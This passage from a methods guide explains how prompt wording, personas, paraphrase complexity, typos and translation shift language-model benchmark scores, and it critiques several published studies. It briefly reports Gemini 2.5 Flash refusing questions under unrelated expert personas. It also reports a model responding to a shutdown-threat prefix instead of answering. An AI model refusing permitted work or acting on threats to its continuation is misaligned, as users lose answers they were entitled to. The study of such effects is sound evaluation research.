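Each loss is for the worst variant in its group, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. Claude Opus 4.5's 6.5-point loss came from runs of extra spaces, while typos lowered its score by 4.3 points and spaces around punctuation by only 0.2. The word-level group also has six variants while the others have three, and the worst of six tends to look worse than the worst of three even when all are equally harmful. The loss also depends on how much of the text is changed. By default, the typo program gives each word a 50% chance of being damaged, which is far above the error rate of most careless typists.

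With those reservations, damaging the text and rewording it had clearly different effects. At worst, typos and spacing changes lowered each model's score by 6 to 9.5 points, while paraphrases lowered no model's score by more than 1.2 points, except GPT-5's. All three paraphrases raised the scores of the two Llama-3.1 models. The damage rarely made items unanswerable. A GPT-5 judge checked 2,400 items with typos or with missing, merged or split words, and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer.

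Nearly every change except padding lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, including the persona (4.0), the emotional phrase (4.1) and spaces around punctuation (3.7), which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1. Such similar losses from such different changes may have a common cause that has little to do with wording. Running the unchanged prompt a second time would have been the first way to check this.

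The persona and the emotional phrase made little difference to most models. Each lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and the three Qwen models by a point or less. The exceptions were GPT-5 and the two Llama-3.1 models. The persona lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 5.3 points and Llama-3.1-8B's from 43.5% to 28.7%. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the smaller model scored 16.2% with the persona and 10.7% with quotation marks as padding. Guessing would score higher on most of these benchmarks, so many responses probably contained no answer that Brittlebench's scorer could read. The scorer accepts only a letter inside a special answer tag. Romanou and colleagues do not report the valid-answer rates that would confirm this explanation.

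Worked examples made some models more sensitive to padding, although they made models less sensitive to template changes in the experiments by Chatterjee and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points without worked examples and by 27.3 points with them.

Blank space evidently affects some models' scores, so an ordinary sentence is probably a safer filler for equalizing prompt lengths. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, padded the shorter prompts with blank space until all had the same number of characters. In Brittlebench, adding five spaces at each end lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 5.4 points and Llama-3.1-70B's by 6.3, but raised Claude Opus 4.5's by 1.5.

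Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the prompt. They recorded a 1 or a 0 for every item under every condition and split the variance of these marks in two:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

The variance between items comes from differences in difficulty. If a model gets an item right in a share *p* of the conditions, the variance within that item is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero if the model is always right or always wrong, and peaks at 0.25 if it is right half the time. Variance within items made up about half of the total for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

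These shares are upper bounds on the prompt's influence, because Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once. Some answers would have changed if the same prompt had been run twice, and the method counts those changes as prompt effects. A model that answered at random would appear almost entirely prompt-sensitive. Run-to-run variation could also account for some of the 63% of cases in which a single change altered the ranking of the six open models.

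### Nine phrases, one run each

One informal experiment shows how easily a framing effect can appear when nobody repeats the measurement. It compared the bare prompt with nine phrases placed before each item, including flattery, guilt, urgency, a threat, an expert role and advice to take a deep breath. The models were small and large versions of gpt-oss, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

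On GPQA Diamond, all nine phrases lowered the median score, by 1.2% (the threat) to 6.8% (urgency) of the baseline. The relative standard error of a score was 8.6%. For a model that scores 40%, the standard error would be about 3.4 points and the largest shift 2.7 points, so none of the shifts can be distinguished from noise. The nine negative results are not independent evidence, because every phrase was compared with the same single baseline run for each model. If those baseline scores were slightly high by chance, every phrase would appear harmful. The experiment also had no neutral sentence for comparison, so even a real loss might have come from adding any text at all.

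The expert role lowered the median TruthfulQA score by 12.0%, three times the relative standard error of 4.0%, so this drop is harder to dismiss as noise. The phrase also included an instruction to be "rigorous and precise", which may have caused the drop. The advice to take a deep breath raised the TruthfulQA score by 2.4% and lowered the GPQA score by 2.3%, which gives no reason to recommend it for multiple-choice tests.

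### Asking the same question a hundred times

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have published several experiments that repeat each question far more times. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 100 times per prompt. Two of the prompts began "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

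Between asking and ordering, GPT-4o's share of correct answers differed by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Picking the most extreme of 198 questions exaggerates the effect, but with 100 attempts per prompt, chance alone would rarely produce a gap much above 20 points.

These gaps largely cancelled out over the whole benchmark. Meincke and colleagues counted how many questions each model answered correctly in at least 51, 90 or 100 of the 100 attempts. They compared the order with the polite request at each threshold for two models, and only one of the six differences was statistically significant. With the order, the share of questions that met the 51-attempt threshold was 6.6 points lower for GPT-4o-mini but 4.0 points higher for GPT-4o. Politeness may have a real effect on one model, but there is no sign of a consistent effect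 across models.

The format instruction had a more consistent effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed the sentence asking for "The correct answer is" followed by the answer, the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 attempts fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The share answered correctly in most attempts fell by only 1.5 points for one model and rose by 1.5 for the other. The instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent without helping the models get many more questions right.

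In a later report in the series, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight prompt additions, including threats and bribes, on five models. The additions ranged from "This is very important to my career!" to the offer of a trillion-dollar tip. Of the 40 comparisons with the baseline on GPQA Diamond, five were statistically significant, and most effects were small. An elaborate story about a mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on 100 MMLU-Pro engineering questions by almost 10 points, but the other models showed no similar gain.

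The report also describes swings of up to 36 points on single questions. These are weaker evidence than the 61-point gap because each question had only 25 attempts per prompt. Among a few hundred questions that a model gets right about half the time, chance alone could produce gaps that large on some of them.

Rude prompts appeared to raise scores in a small test but not in a larger one. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 questions in five tones and found that GPT-4o scored 80.8% with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones, a difference equivalent to two questions. The same researchers also tested GPT-4o on 570 MMLU questions with new prefixes. Over ten runs, it averaged 88.5% with the very polite prefix and 88.2% with the very rude one. Across all seven prefixes, the gap between the best and worst tone ranged from 0.8 to 3.0 points among the four models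 tested.

Cai and colleagues tested three other models on 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects, with ten runs of each and a paired comparison. Very rude prompts significantly lowered accuracy only in some humanities subjects, and only for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout. The effects mostly lost significance when the researchers pooled the subjects.

A small difference in average score can hide a larger number of changed answers. The largest gap in Kumar and Dobariya's experiment was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which scored 88.2% with the neutral prefix and 85.3% with the rude one, a difference of 17 questions. With the rude prefix, it lost 25 questions that it had answered correctly with the neutral one, so it must have gained eight others. On one of the 25, a business ethics question, it gave no answer and replied that the answer could not be determined. On about 20, it picked a plausible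 wrong option, often after a shortcut in its reasoning, as might be expected after an instruction to answer immediately.

Tone had a much larger effect on response length. Flash Lite wrote 1,222 tokens on average with the neutral prefix and 2,195 with the polite one. If an evaluator limits response length, this difference could affect accuracy, because a response may be cut off before its answer line.

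### When the answer line goes missing

*LLMs on Drugs* (Doudkin, 2025) is the clearest example of a framing that changes the form of the answer. Doudkin gave GPT-5-mini 100 ARC-Challenge items under each of five prefixes, a sober control and four that cast the model as being on a drug. The instruction, the same in every condition, required "Answer:" followed by a letter. Responses could use at most 300 tokens, and the scorer marked any response without a letter as wrong. Accuracy fell from 45% with the control to 10% with the alcohol prefix.

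Doudkin also published the number of missing letters, which makes it possible to check where the points went.

| Prefix | Correct, of 100 | No letter found | Accuracy where a letter was found | Drop from control | Part due to missing letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober control | 45 | 21 | 57% | | |
| Cannabis | 30 | 38 | 48% | 15 | about 10 |
| Cocaine | 21 | 55 | 47% | 24 | about 19 |
| LSD | 19 | 53 | 40% | 26 | about 18 |
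| Alcohol | 10 | 60 | 25% | 35 | about 22 |

The last column shows how far the score would have fallen if the readable answers had stayed as accurate as the control's. With the alcohol prefix, 40 answers were readable. At the control's 57% accuracy, about 23 of them would be correct, so missing answer lines account for roughly 22 of the 35 points lost. The other 13 come from lower accuracy among the readable answers. Missing answer lines account for between three-fifths and four-fifths of each drop, assuming that the items without them were about as hard as the rest. That assumption can't be confirmed from the counts alone.

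Even the remaining loss may not be a loss of ability. Doudkin's script accepts the first option letter it finds, so a chatty response gives it more chances to pick up the wrong one. In the control condition, GPT-5-mini scored only 57% among its readable answers, while the older Gemma-2-9B averaged 90% on ARC-Challenge with Hua and colleagues' judge. This suggests that Doudkin's set-up was failing to credit correct answers even without a drug. Having a judge reread the saved responses, and rerunning the test with a higher token limit, would show how much of the effect remains.

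Personas can also lead to open refusals. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested expert and low-knowledge roles on six models, with 25 attempts at each of 198 GPQA Diamond and 300 MMLU-Pro questions. When the role was an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in 10.56 of 25 attempts on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. It therefore gave valid answers in at most 58% of attempts under those prompts, whatever it knew about the subject.

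Basil and colleagues found that no expert persona reliably improved accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even when it matched the question's subject. On MMLU-Pro, five expert personas raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score, one of them by 8.9 points, but none significantly helped any other model. Low-knowledge personas often lowered scores. One of them cast the model as "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese". A model that then answers physics questions badly may be following the instruction to play a role, so its lower score may reflect that as much as sensitivity to wording.

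A model can respond to the framing instead of the question. In the report on threats and tips, one prefix was an email from "Dan" to "Ethan" saying that the model would be shut down if it failed the question. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored significantly worse on GPQA Diamond with this prefix. When Meincke and colleagues read the responses, they found that the model had engaged with the email instead of answering.

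The scorer is most likely to fail when the requested answer format changes. Mehta compared five formats on seven benchmarks with four instruction-tuned models. When the instruction asked for a JSON object (a standard format for structured data) and no other markup, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its responses with the markup for a block of code. The scorer could read only 2.8% of the responses, and accuracy was 0.7%. The gap between the best and worst formats, averaged over the benchmarks, was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B.

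Across all of Mehta's combinations of model, benchmark and format, accuracy correlated strongly with the share of readable answers (0.825). Part of this correlation is automatic, since an unreadable answer counts as wrong. Mehta also limited responses to 24 tokens, which leaves almost no room for reasoning in the format that asks for it before the answer. Changes to the answer format and changes to the framing are best tested in separate experiments, each keeping the other's wording exactly the same.

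## How to paraphrase questions at several levels of complexity

A complexity level is one step in a series of paraphrases that runs from plain to elaborate language. Unlike adding a framing phrase, paraphrasing changes the question itself, so a model may also score lower because the new question is harder for reasons other than its style, or because it no longer has the same answer. In a good series, only the elaborateness changes from level to level, and each level has measurements that another evaluator can use to write comparable paraphrases.

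### Building the series

The usual starting point is a reading grade. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a person needs to read a text:

reading grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

*Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs*, which varies complexity, typos and confused words separately, uses this formula to define four levels: grades 4–6, 7–9, 10–12 and 13–20. The following versions of the barometer question fit these bands.

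| Level | Wording | Words | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, plain | A barometer measures one property of air. Which one is it? | 11 | 4.8 |
| 2, original | Which property of air does a barometer measure? | 8 | 8.2 |
| 3, educated | Which property of air would a person determine by consulting a barometer? | 12 | 10.7 |
| 4, elaborate | Which property of air constitutes the quantity that a barometer, when suitably employed, enables an observer to ascertain? | 18 | 15.0 |
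| Control, long but plain | This question is about air. A barometer measures one property of air. Which property of air is it? | 18 | 5.1 |

The reading grade is a coarse measure for short questions, because one extra syllable in an eight-word question raises it by about 1.5 grades. It also can't distinguish a rare word from a common one of the same length, so each level needs a measure of word rarity. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) uses the geometric mean of the words' frequencies in a large collection of text. If one word of a two-word phrase occurs 100 times per million words and the other once, the phrase scores √(100 × 1) = 10. Clause depth is the number of clauses nested inside one another. Level 4 has a depth of two, because "when suitably employed" is inside a clause that modifies "the quantity".

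Length is the hardest feature to hold constant. One ARC-Challenge item in the writing-style experiment, about a planet that rotates faster after a meteorite impact, has 19 words in its plainest version and 40 in its most elaborate. If a model does worse on the elaborate version, the cause could be the language or the extra text, so the table includes a long but plain control. If a model fails at level 4 but answers the control correctly, the language is the cause.

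The plainest version of each question, level 1, should also be a paraphrase. Benchmark questions are public, so a model may have been trained on the original text. If it scores lower on an elaborate paraphrase than on the original, the cause could be the elaborate language or the loss of familiar wording. Comparing level 4 with level 1 avoids this problem because both wordings are new. The experiment should still include the original as an extra condition, because the difference in score between it and level 1 estimates the effect of rewording alone.

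The options should keep their original wording and order. Janeiro and colleagues found that rewording only the correct options can by itself raise a score. To study the effect of the options' wording, an evaluator can reword all of them in a separate run and leave the question unchanged.

### Checking that it is still the same question

The first check is to have someone who has not seen the original question answer the paraphrase, and see whether they choose the option that is correct in the original. That person needs to know the subject well enough to answer the original, because otherwise we can't tell whether a wrong answer is due to the wording.

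The second check is to compare the two versions for additions and omissions. In the writing-style experiment, a language model from a different family than the one that wrote the paraphrase does this. A version passes only if it asks the same question, keeps every fact, number and name, adds nothing that helps with the answer and omits nothing needed for it. It also helps to record what kind of material the paraphrase added, such as an explanation or an embellishment, and whether the text matches its intended level. The similar rubric for *German4All* (2025), a set of German paraphrases at five difficulty levels, includes both.

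It is easy to add clues by accident. If "air" becomes "the atmosphere" in the barometer question, a model might pick "pressure" by association, because "atmospheric pressure" is a stock phrase. Elaborate wording can also add small claims that the original doesn't make. The elaborate version of the planet item calls the acceleration "appreciable", although the original doesn't indicate its size. The word doesn't change the answer, and the judge accepted the item.

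Strict checking eliminates many questions. In the writing-style experiment, only 161 of the 1,172 ARC-Challenge items (14%) had four versions that all passed. Lu and colleagues had three annotators compare a common and a rare wording of each GSM8K problem with the original, and kept a pair only when all three were certain that the meaning matched. That left 738 of 1,319 problems. The remaining questions are presumably the easiest to rewrite, so a result from them may not hold for the whole benchmark.

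Looser checks make it harder to tell what lowered the score. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded about 300 questions from each part of ARC and left the options unchanged. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered questions that the other had reworded, and accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points for both. But the automatic checks only confirmed that the new question was not empty, differed from the old one and was at least 60% as long. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had gained or lost information, so the drop was measured partly on questions whose content had changed.

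The largest experiment of this kind has the same weakness. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested 34 models on them. On MMLU, 28 models did worse with paraphrases than with the original wording, five did about the same and one did better. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. The average model gave at least two different answers across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions.

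Lunardi and colleagues did not check the paraphrases by hand, and their instructions to GPT-4o mini could have damaged some items. They told it to avoid negations, which is risky for a question that asks which option is *not* true. They also told it to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", but each HellaSwag item is a fragment whose continuation the tested model is supposed to choose. As evidence that the paraphrases kept the meaning, Lunardi and colleagues point out that models gave more distinct answers as the number of paraphrases grew. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so that number would have grown with faulty paraphrases too.

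Adding detail to a vague prompt is a different experiment from paraphrasing it, because the detail gives the model more information. In *DETAIL Matters* (2025), GPT-4's accuracy was 60% with vague prompts and reached 91% with detailed ones, though the higher figure also depended on taking the most common of several sampled answers. The gain therefore doesn't measure sensitivity to wording.

### When a model writes the paraphrases

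Evaluators use a language model to write paraphrases because writing thousands by hand is rarely practical. Model-written text tends to be unusually predictable, which may make it easier for other models to read. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used the older model GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of personal stories before and after rewriting, where lower perplexity means more predictable text. The average was 22.8 for the originals, 17.7 after GPT-5.4 rewrote them, 20.7 after Claude Sonnet and 21.8 after Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) also found much lower perplexity in a LLaMA model's rephrasings than in the source texts. Model-written paraphrases at an "elaborate" level may therefore contain rare words in very ordinary sequences, and a test that uses them may underestimate how hard a person's convoluted prose would be.

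Some evidence suggests that familiar wording helps models answer. Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for ten common and ten rare wordings of each problem and kept the most common and the rarest. Their GSM8K pairs were almost equally long, averaging 25.9 and 25.3 words, with reading grades of 4.4 and 6.4. The common wording raised accuracy by about 8 points on GSM8K for GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the gain was about 2 points. Larger models did not gain less. Among seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest gained 5.2 points on GSM8K and the largest gained 7.6.

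Lu and colleagues propose that a model predicts common words better because it sees them more often in training. They argue mathematically that more frequent wording leads to lower prediction error, but lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a correct answer. An earlier experiment by Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), reported in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, gives this explanation little support. They applied 26 kinds of rewording to the instructions of 120 tasks and searched a web collection of 350 billion tokens for the closest match to each version. The rewordings that worked best were not generally closer to text in the collection than the others. Both findings can be true, since a sentence can be full of common words without resembling any particular text.

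The GSM8K scores are also oddly low. Qwen2.5-7B got 59.5% with rare wording and 67.1% with common wording, but other researchers, discussed below, measured 87.6% for it on GSM8K's original questions. The prompt or the scorer may have lost many correct answers, or both rewordings may have made the problems harder. Until that gap is explained, the 2-point gain on CommonsenseQA is the safer guide to multiple-choice tests.

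An evaluator can reduce the problem by having two models from different developers write the paraphrases and having people write a sample at each level. If complexity has the same effect whoever wrote the paraphrases, the writer's style is unlikely to be the cause. Reporting each level's perplexity would also show whether the supposedly difficult text is hard for a model to predict.

### BenchDrift: twenty wordings of one question

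*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchDrift, an IBM system that generates many versions of each question and records every time a model's answer changes between right and wrong. The August 2026 experiment tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of MMLU, GSM8K and MATH-Hard.

The language model Mistral-Large wrote the candidate versions. The changes fell into four groups: wording and style, the names of things, tone and context (including ten occupational personas, such as a chef or a detective), and structure. GPT-OSS-120B then judged whether a reader with only the new version would reach the original answer, and discarded the version if not. On average, 20.2 versions per problem remained (range 3 to 92). The models under test answered each version once, at temperature 0, and wrote out their reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B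 graded the answers.

Thakur and colleagues report three accuracies. The reported score uses the original wording. The worst case counts a problem as correct only if the model answered the original and every variant correctly, and the best case counts it if the model answered at least one of them correctly. The table gives these figures for MMLU. Its last two columns, calculated from them, show how often a model that got the original right got at least one variant wrong, and how often a model that got the original wrong got at least one variant right.

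| Model | Worst | Reported | Best | Right answers lost | Wrong answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23.4% | 81.2% | 97.0% | 71% | 84% |
| Phi-4 | 21.4% | 80.6% | 95.6% | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.0% | 72.0% | 95.4% | 71% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.2% | 68.0% | 94.8% | 78% | 84% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 13.6% | 64.4% | 95.0% | 79% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.4% | 62.2% | 92.6% | 74% | 80% |
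| Mistral-7B | 14.2% | 54.8% | 92.4% | 74% | 83% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 5.8% | 46.4% | 89.6% | 88% | 81% |

Across all three benchmarks, the average gap between worst and best was 74.7 points. Thakur and colleagues conclude that a score from a single wording is not a stable estimate of a model's ability, and that the best models' scores depend most on wording. Both conclusions should be checked with some arithmetic before anyone relies on them.

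### What a worst case can and cannot show

Suppose a model has an independent 95% chance of answering each of a problem's 20 variants correctly. It would get all 20 right for only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of problems, even though its average accuracy is 95% and no wording is harder for it than another. That share falls as the number of variants grows, from 86% with three variants to under 1% with 92. Thakur and colleagues give the average number of variants as 20.2 in one place and "roughly 13" in another, and 13 variants would raise the 36% to 51%.

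The best case has the opposite problem, because a model that guesses blindly among four options has a 99.7% chance of getting at least one of 20 variants right. Thakur and colleagues describe a change from wrong to right as a hidden capability, but on MMLU some of those changes will be lucky guesses. The 25% chance level for a single wording doesn't apply to the worst case either. GPT-OSS-20B's worst case of 23.4% is close to that level, but blind guessing over 20 wordings would give a worst case of practically zero.

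Real questions differ in difficulty, so the independence assumption is too simple. But the MMLU figures are still consistent with a high average. GPT-OSS-20B was right on every version of 23.4% of the questions and wrong on every version of 3.0%. If it answered the remaining 73.6% correctly about 79% of the time, regardless of wording, its average would be 81.2% on both the originals and the variants.

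The claim about strong models is also mostly arithmetic. Thakur and colleagues subtract the answers gained from the answers lost, and find that this difference rises almost linearly with the reported score (correlation 0.98). But a model that gets 81% right has 81 answers per hundred to lose and only 19 to gain. If all models lost the same share of their right answers and recovered the same share of their wrong ones, the correlation would be perfect. The last two columns of the table come fairly close to this. The stronger models did not lose a larger share of their right answers, and on GSM8K they lost a much smaller share, about 60% for the two strongest compared with over 90% for the three weakest.

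Across all models and benchmarks, adding blank space made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, while splitting a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. The most harmful changes were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, which random variation would not produce. Rewriting a problem in a program-like form made 41.2% of correct answers wrong and corrected 21.6% of wrong ones. The average reported score was about 59%, so if those rates held evenly across models and benchmarks, this change cut accuracy by roughly 16 points.

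Some of that harm may come from variants that no longer contain the whole problem. Thakur and colleagues' opening example is a sum about the thickness of four books, which Phi-4 failed when the problem was rewritten as a series of questions. The printed excerpt begins by asking how much thinner the third book is than the second, a fact the original problem supplied. Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information, which was correct if the full variant leaves out the measurements. If some kinds of rewriting often break the question, the same kinds would also do the most harm across models.

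Nobody checked the variants or the marking by hand, but Thakur and colleagues reran the experiment with different models as writer, validator and judge. Changing only the writer changed the average share of problems lost by 1.7 points. Changing the validator and judge together lowered it from 45.9% to 36.2%, and the lowest figure from any combination was 34.0%. The paper describes these shifts as within its margins of error, but the 9.7-point drop from changing the validator and judge is larger than any of those margins, which are at most 4.4 points. The order of the models by fragility hardly changed (a correlation of at least 0.98), so the ranking is more reliable than the estimates of how many problems the models lose.

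Variants about the same length as the original turned 19.6% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 28.9% for shorter variants and 34.7% for those more than twice as long. Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes are not just a result of making problems easier. The comparison doesn't separate length from complexity, because a rewrite that changes the length a lot also changes more of the content and has more chances to introduce a mistake. Even among the answers to which a model had given the highest probabilities, variants turned 18.5% wrong.

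For most purposes, average accuracy over all variants is a better main result to report than worst-case accuracy. Worst-case accuracy suits the stricter question of whether a model can be trusted on an item however someone words it, but it requires the same number of variants for every item and every model. Repeated runs of the unchanged question would show how low worst-case accuracy falls without any rewording.

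### Varying complexity, typos and confused words separately

The writing-style experiment comes closest to a direct test of complexity. It crosses the four reading levels with four amounts of typos (none, 5%, 12% or 20% of eligible words) and three amounts of confused words, such as "then" for "than", so each item has 48 versions. The writer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had up to 20 attempts to hit each target grade and was given the measured grades of its earlier attempts. GPT-5.4 Mini then checked the meaning.

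Four models answered 100 ARC-Challenge items three times per version at temperature 0, giving 57,600 responses. These are the average accuracies at each level:

| Model | Grades 4–6 | Grades 7–9 | Grades 10–12 | Grades 13–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 90.6% | 91.1% | 91.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.2% | 94.4% | 95.5% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 98.0% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.7% |
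| Mistral Small | 90.2% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

All four models did best at the third level and worst at the fourth. Between those levels, scores fell by 1.4 points for two models and 3.7 for the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among those that lost 3.7 points, so it did not obviously benefit from having a model from its own family write the questions. Typos and confused words had no significant effect on ARC-Challenge. Losses from typos were much larger in Brittlebench, but its program damaged words far more often. Many of the short questions also contained no word that could be confused, so the test of confused words was weak.

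The experiment's explanation for the pattern is that very simple language leaves too much out and very formal language adds too much decoration. This is hard to accept given the results on GSM8K, where all four models did worst at the third level and three of them did best at the second. Quirks in how particular questions were paraphrased at particular levels could produce such opposite patterns more easily than a general preference for moderately formal language could.

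The complexity effect is also less certain than the statistics make it look. Across the four models, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 0.24 points per level, with a *p*-value of 0.027. The calculation accounts for differences between models but not between questions, and the 57,600 responses come from only 100 questions. A gap of 3.7 points equals about four questions. The experiment also didn't control for length. In its advice task, for which lengths are reported, the most elaborate requests averaged 162 words and the other levels averaged 115 to 118.

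### Features that confuse people

A different approach is to check which features of existing questions accompany mistakes. In *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026), Watson, Cho and colleagues at J.P. Morgan labelled 369,837 questions from 13 datasets, including MMLU and ARC, for 17 features known to confuse human readers. GPT-4o answered six paraphrases of each question. They classed a question as safe if none of the six answers was wrong, borderline if one to three were, and risky if four or more were.

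Complex clauses multiplied the odds of a riskier category by 1.76, a lack of specific detail by 2.38, and rare words by only 1.10. This suggests that sentence structure deserves at least as much attention as vocabulary in a graded series of paraphrases.

It is only a suggestion, because complicated sentences may be more common in questions on difficult subjects. The result for complex clauses also relies on a language model's yes-or-no label. When Watson and colleagues counted the clauses instead, questions with more of them were *less* risky (a factor of 0.77 for each step on their scale), and so were longer questions (0.81). Because the label and the count point in opposite directions, they can't both be measuring the difficulty of the sentence. The experiment also used only GPT-4o, so it cannot show whether smaller models have more trouble with complex clauses.

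### How close elaborate wording has come to chance

None of these experiments provides direct evidence that elaborate wording alone lowers accuracy to chance. At the top reading level on ARC-Challenge, the lowest score was Mistral Small's 89.7%, while guessing would score about 25%. On CommonsenseQA, the weakest of Lu and colleagues' three models scored 67.5% with the rarest wordings. Navarro Carranza's lowest score was 69%, even with some faulty paraphrases among the questions. In Brittlebench, paraphrasing lowered most models' scores by about a point or less. BenchDrift's low figures are worst cases over many variants, and none of its changes formed a series from plain to elaborate language.

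There is least evidence about the models most likely to struggle. The writing-style experiment tested four recent commercial chat models on questions that were easy for them in any wording. Lunardi and colleagues tested base models, including Bloom and Mistral-Nemo-Base, but gave them no worked examples and took the most probable next token as the answer. These models scored between 22% and 27% on the original questions of every benchmark. Their scores were almost identical, as they would be if each model always gave the same option number. A harder paraphrase could not have lowered these scores much, so a test of elaborate wording on base models needs a prompt that lets them score well above chance on the plain version.

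## How to test a prompt in a low-resource language

An evaluator who translates a benchmark question must also decide whether to translate the instruction, the worked examples and the options, and which language the model should reply in. Two scores labelled "Swahili" can therefore come from very different prompts.

### What to translate

Below is the barometer item in Swahili, under an English instruction.

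```
Choose the correct option. End with "Answer:" and its letter.

Baromita hupima sifa gani ya hewa?
(A) kasi
(B) kanieneo
(C) unyevu
(D) halijoto
```

It is best to translate the question and options together. If the question is in Swahili and the options are in English, the model has to match words across two languages, and on some items it could pick a likely option without understanding the question. The letters A to D can stay, because replacing them with letters from another script would change the format as well as the language.

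A translation program given the whole instruction may change "Answer:" in the answer line to "Jibu:", and a script that searches for "Answer:" will then miss correct replies. The simplest fix is to keep the answer line identical in every condition and have a speaker of the language check that the translated instruction still specifies it.

A base model relies more on worked examples than on the instruction, so an evaluator testing one should vary the language of the examples. To compare two versions of a model in Swahili, the evaluator can give both the same Swahili examples, then repeat the test with English ones.

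A model that writes out its reasoning may do so in the language of the instruction, so translating the instruction can change both the input and the language of the reasoning. Including an explicit request such as "Reason in English" in every condition keeps the reasoning language constant.

### Four combinations of instruction and question

The basic design crosses the language of the instruction with the language of the question. These scores are invented:

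| | English question | Yoruba question |
|---|---|---|
| English instruction | 88% | 66% |
| Yoruba instruction | 80% | 46% |

The all-English prompt gives the model's ordinary score. Translating only the question costs 22 points, which is the price of working from a Yoruba question when the task itself is clear. Translating only the instruction costs 8 points, and the question can't be to blame for those, because it is still in English. If the two costs simply added up, the all-Yoruba prompt would score 58%. It scores 46%, so the combination costs another 12 points:

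extra cost = (88 − 22 − 8) − 46 = 12

One possible reason is that a model keeps reasoning in English if its prompt contains some English, but reasons in Yoruba and makes more mistakes if the prompt is entirely in Yoruba.

Pairing the Yoruba instruction with the English question is the easiest way to test the translated instruction, even though hardly anyone would write such a prompt. If the score drops sharply with this pairing, the instruction is faulty or the scorer can't parse the replies, and the all-Yoruba score means very little. All four combinations of instruction and question language need the same items, and each needs its own valid-answer rate.

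### Translating one part at a time

The broadest test of these choices is *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025), which covered 35 languages, with about 11 for each task. It used models that are now old: GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mixtral and the multilingual model BLOOMZ. The researchers divided the prompt into four parts: the instruction, the text to work on, the worked examples and the output. They either left each part in the original language or translated it into English with Google Translate, which gave 16 combinations with examples and 8 without.

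The models found answers in a passage, listed names, wrote summaries and judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. None of these tasks was a multiple-choice exam. The models were better at finding something in a text when it stayed in its original language, especially a low-resource one. This result doesn't carry over to multiple-choice tests, because translation hurts answers that must match words in the original passage, and a multiple-choice answer is only a letter.

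The sentence-judging task is the closest to multiple choice because it has three fixed answers. On this task, the language of the instruction made almost no difference. English examples worked slightly better than examples in the original language in nine of the 11 languages, but the difference was statistically significant in only five.

Mondshine and colleagues conclude that partial translation consistently beats both full translation and none, with improvements in 92% and 90% of languages. But they compared the best of all the combinations with two fixed ones that were also among the candidates, so the best could never score lower. In the sentence-judging task, which had 12 combinations, the best one for Swahili scored 73%, while English scored 69%. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to be better at Swahili than at English. Each score came from 250 examples and has a standard error of about 3 points,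 so picking the highest of 12 could easily add a few points by luck. Choosing the combination on half of the items and scoring it on the other half would remove that advantage.

They also used a fairer calculation, which averages the score differences across all pairs of prompts that differ only in the language of one part. This method suits any experiment of this kind.

### When translating into English first helps

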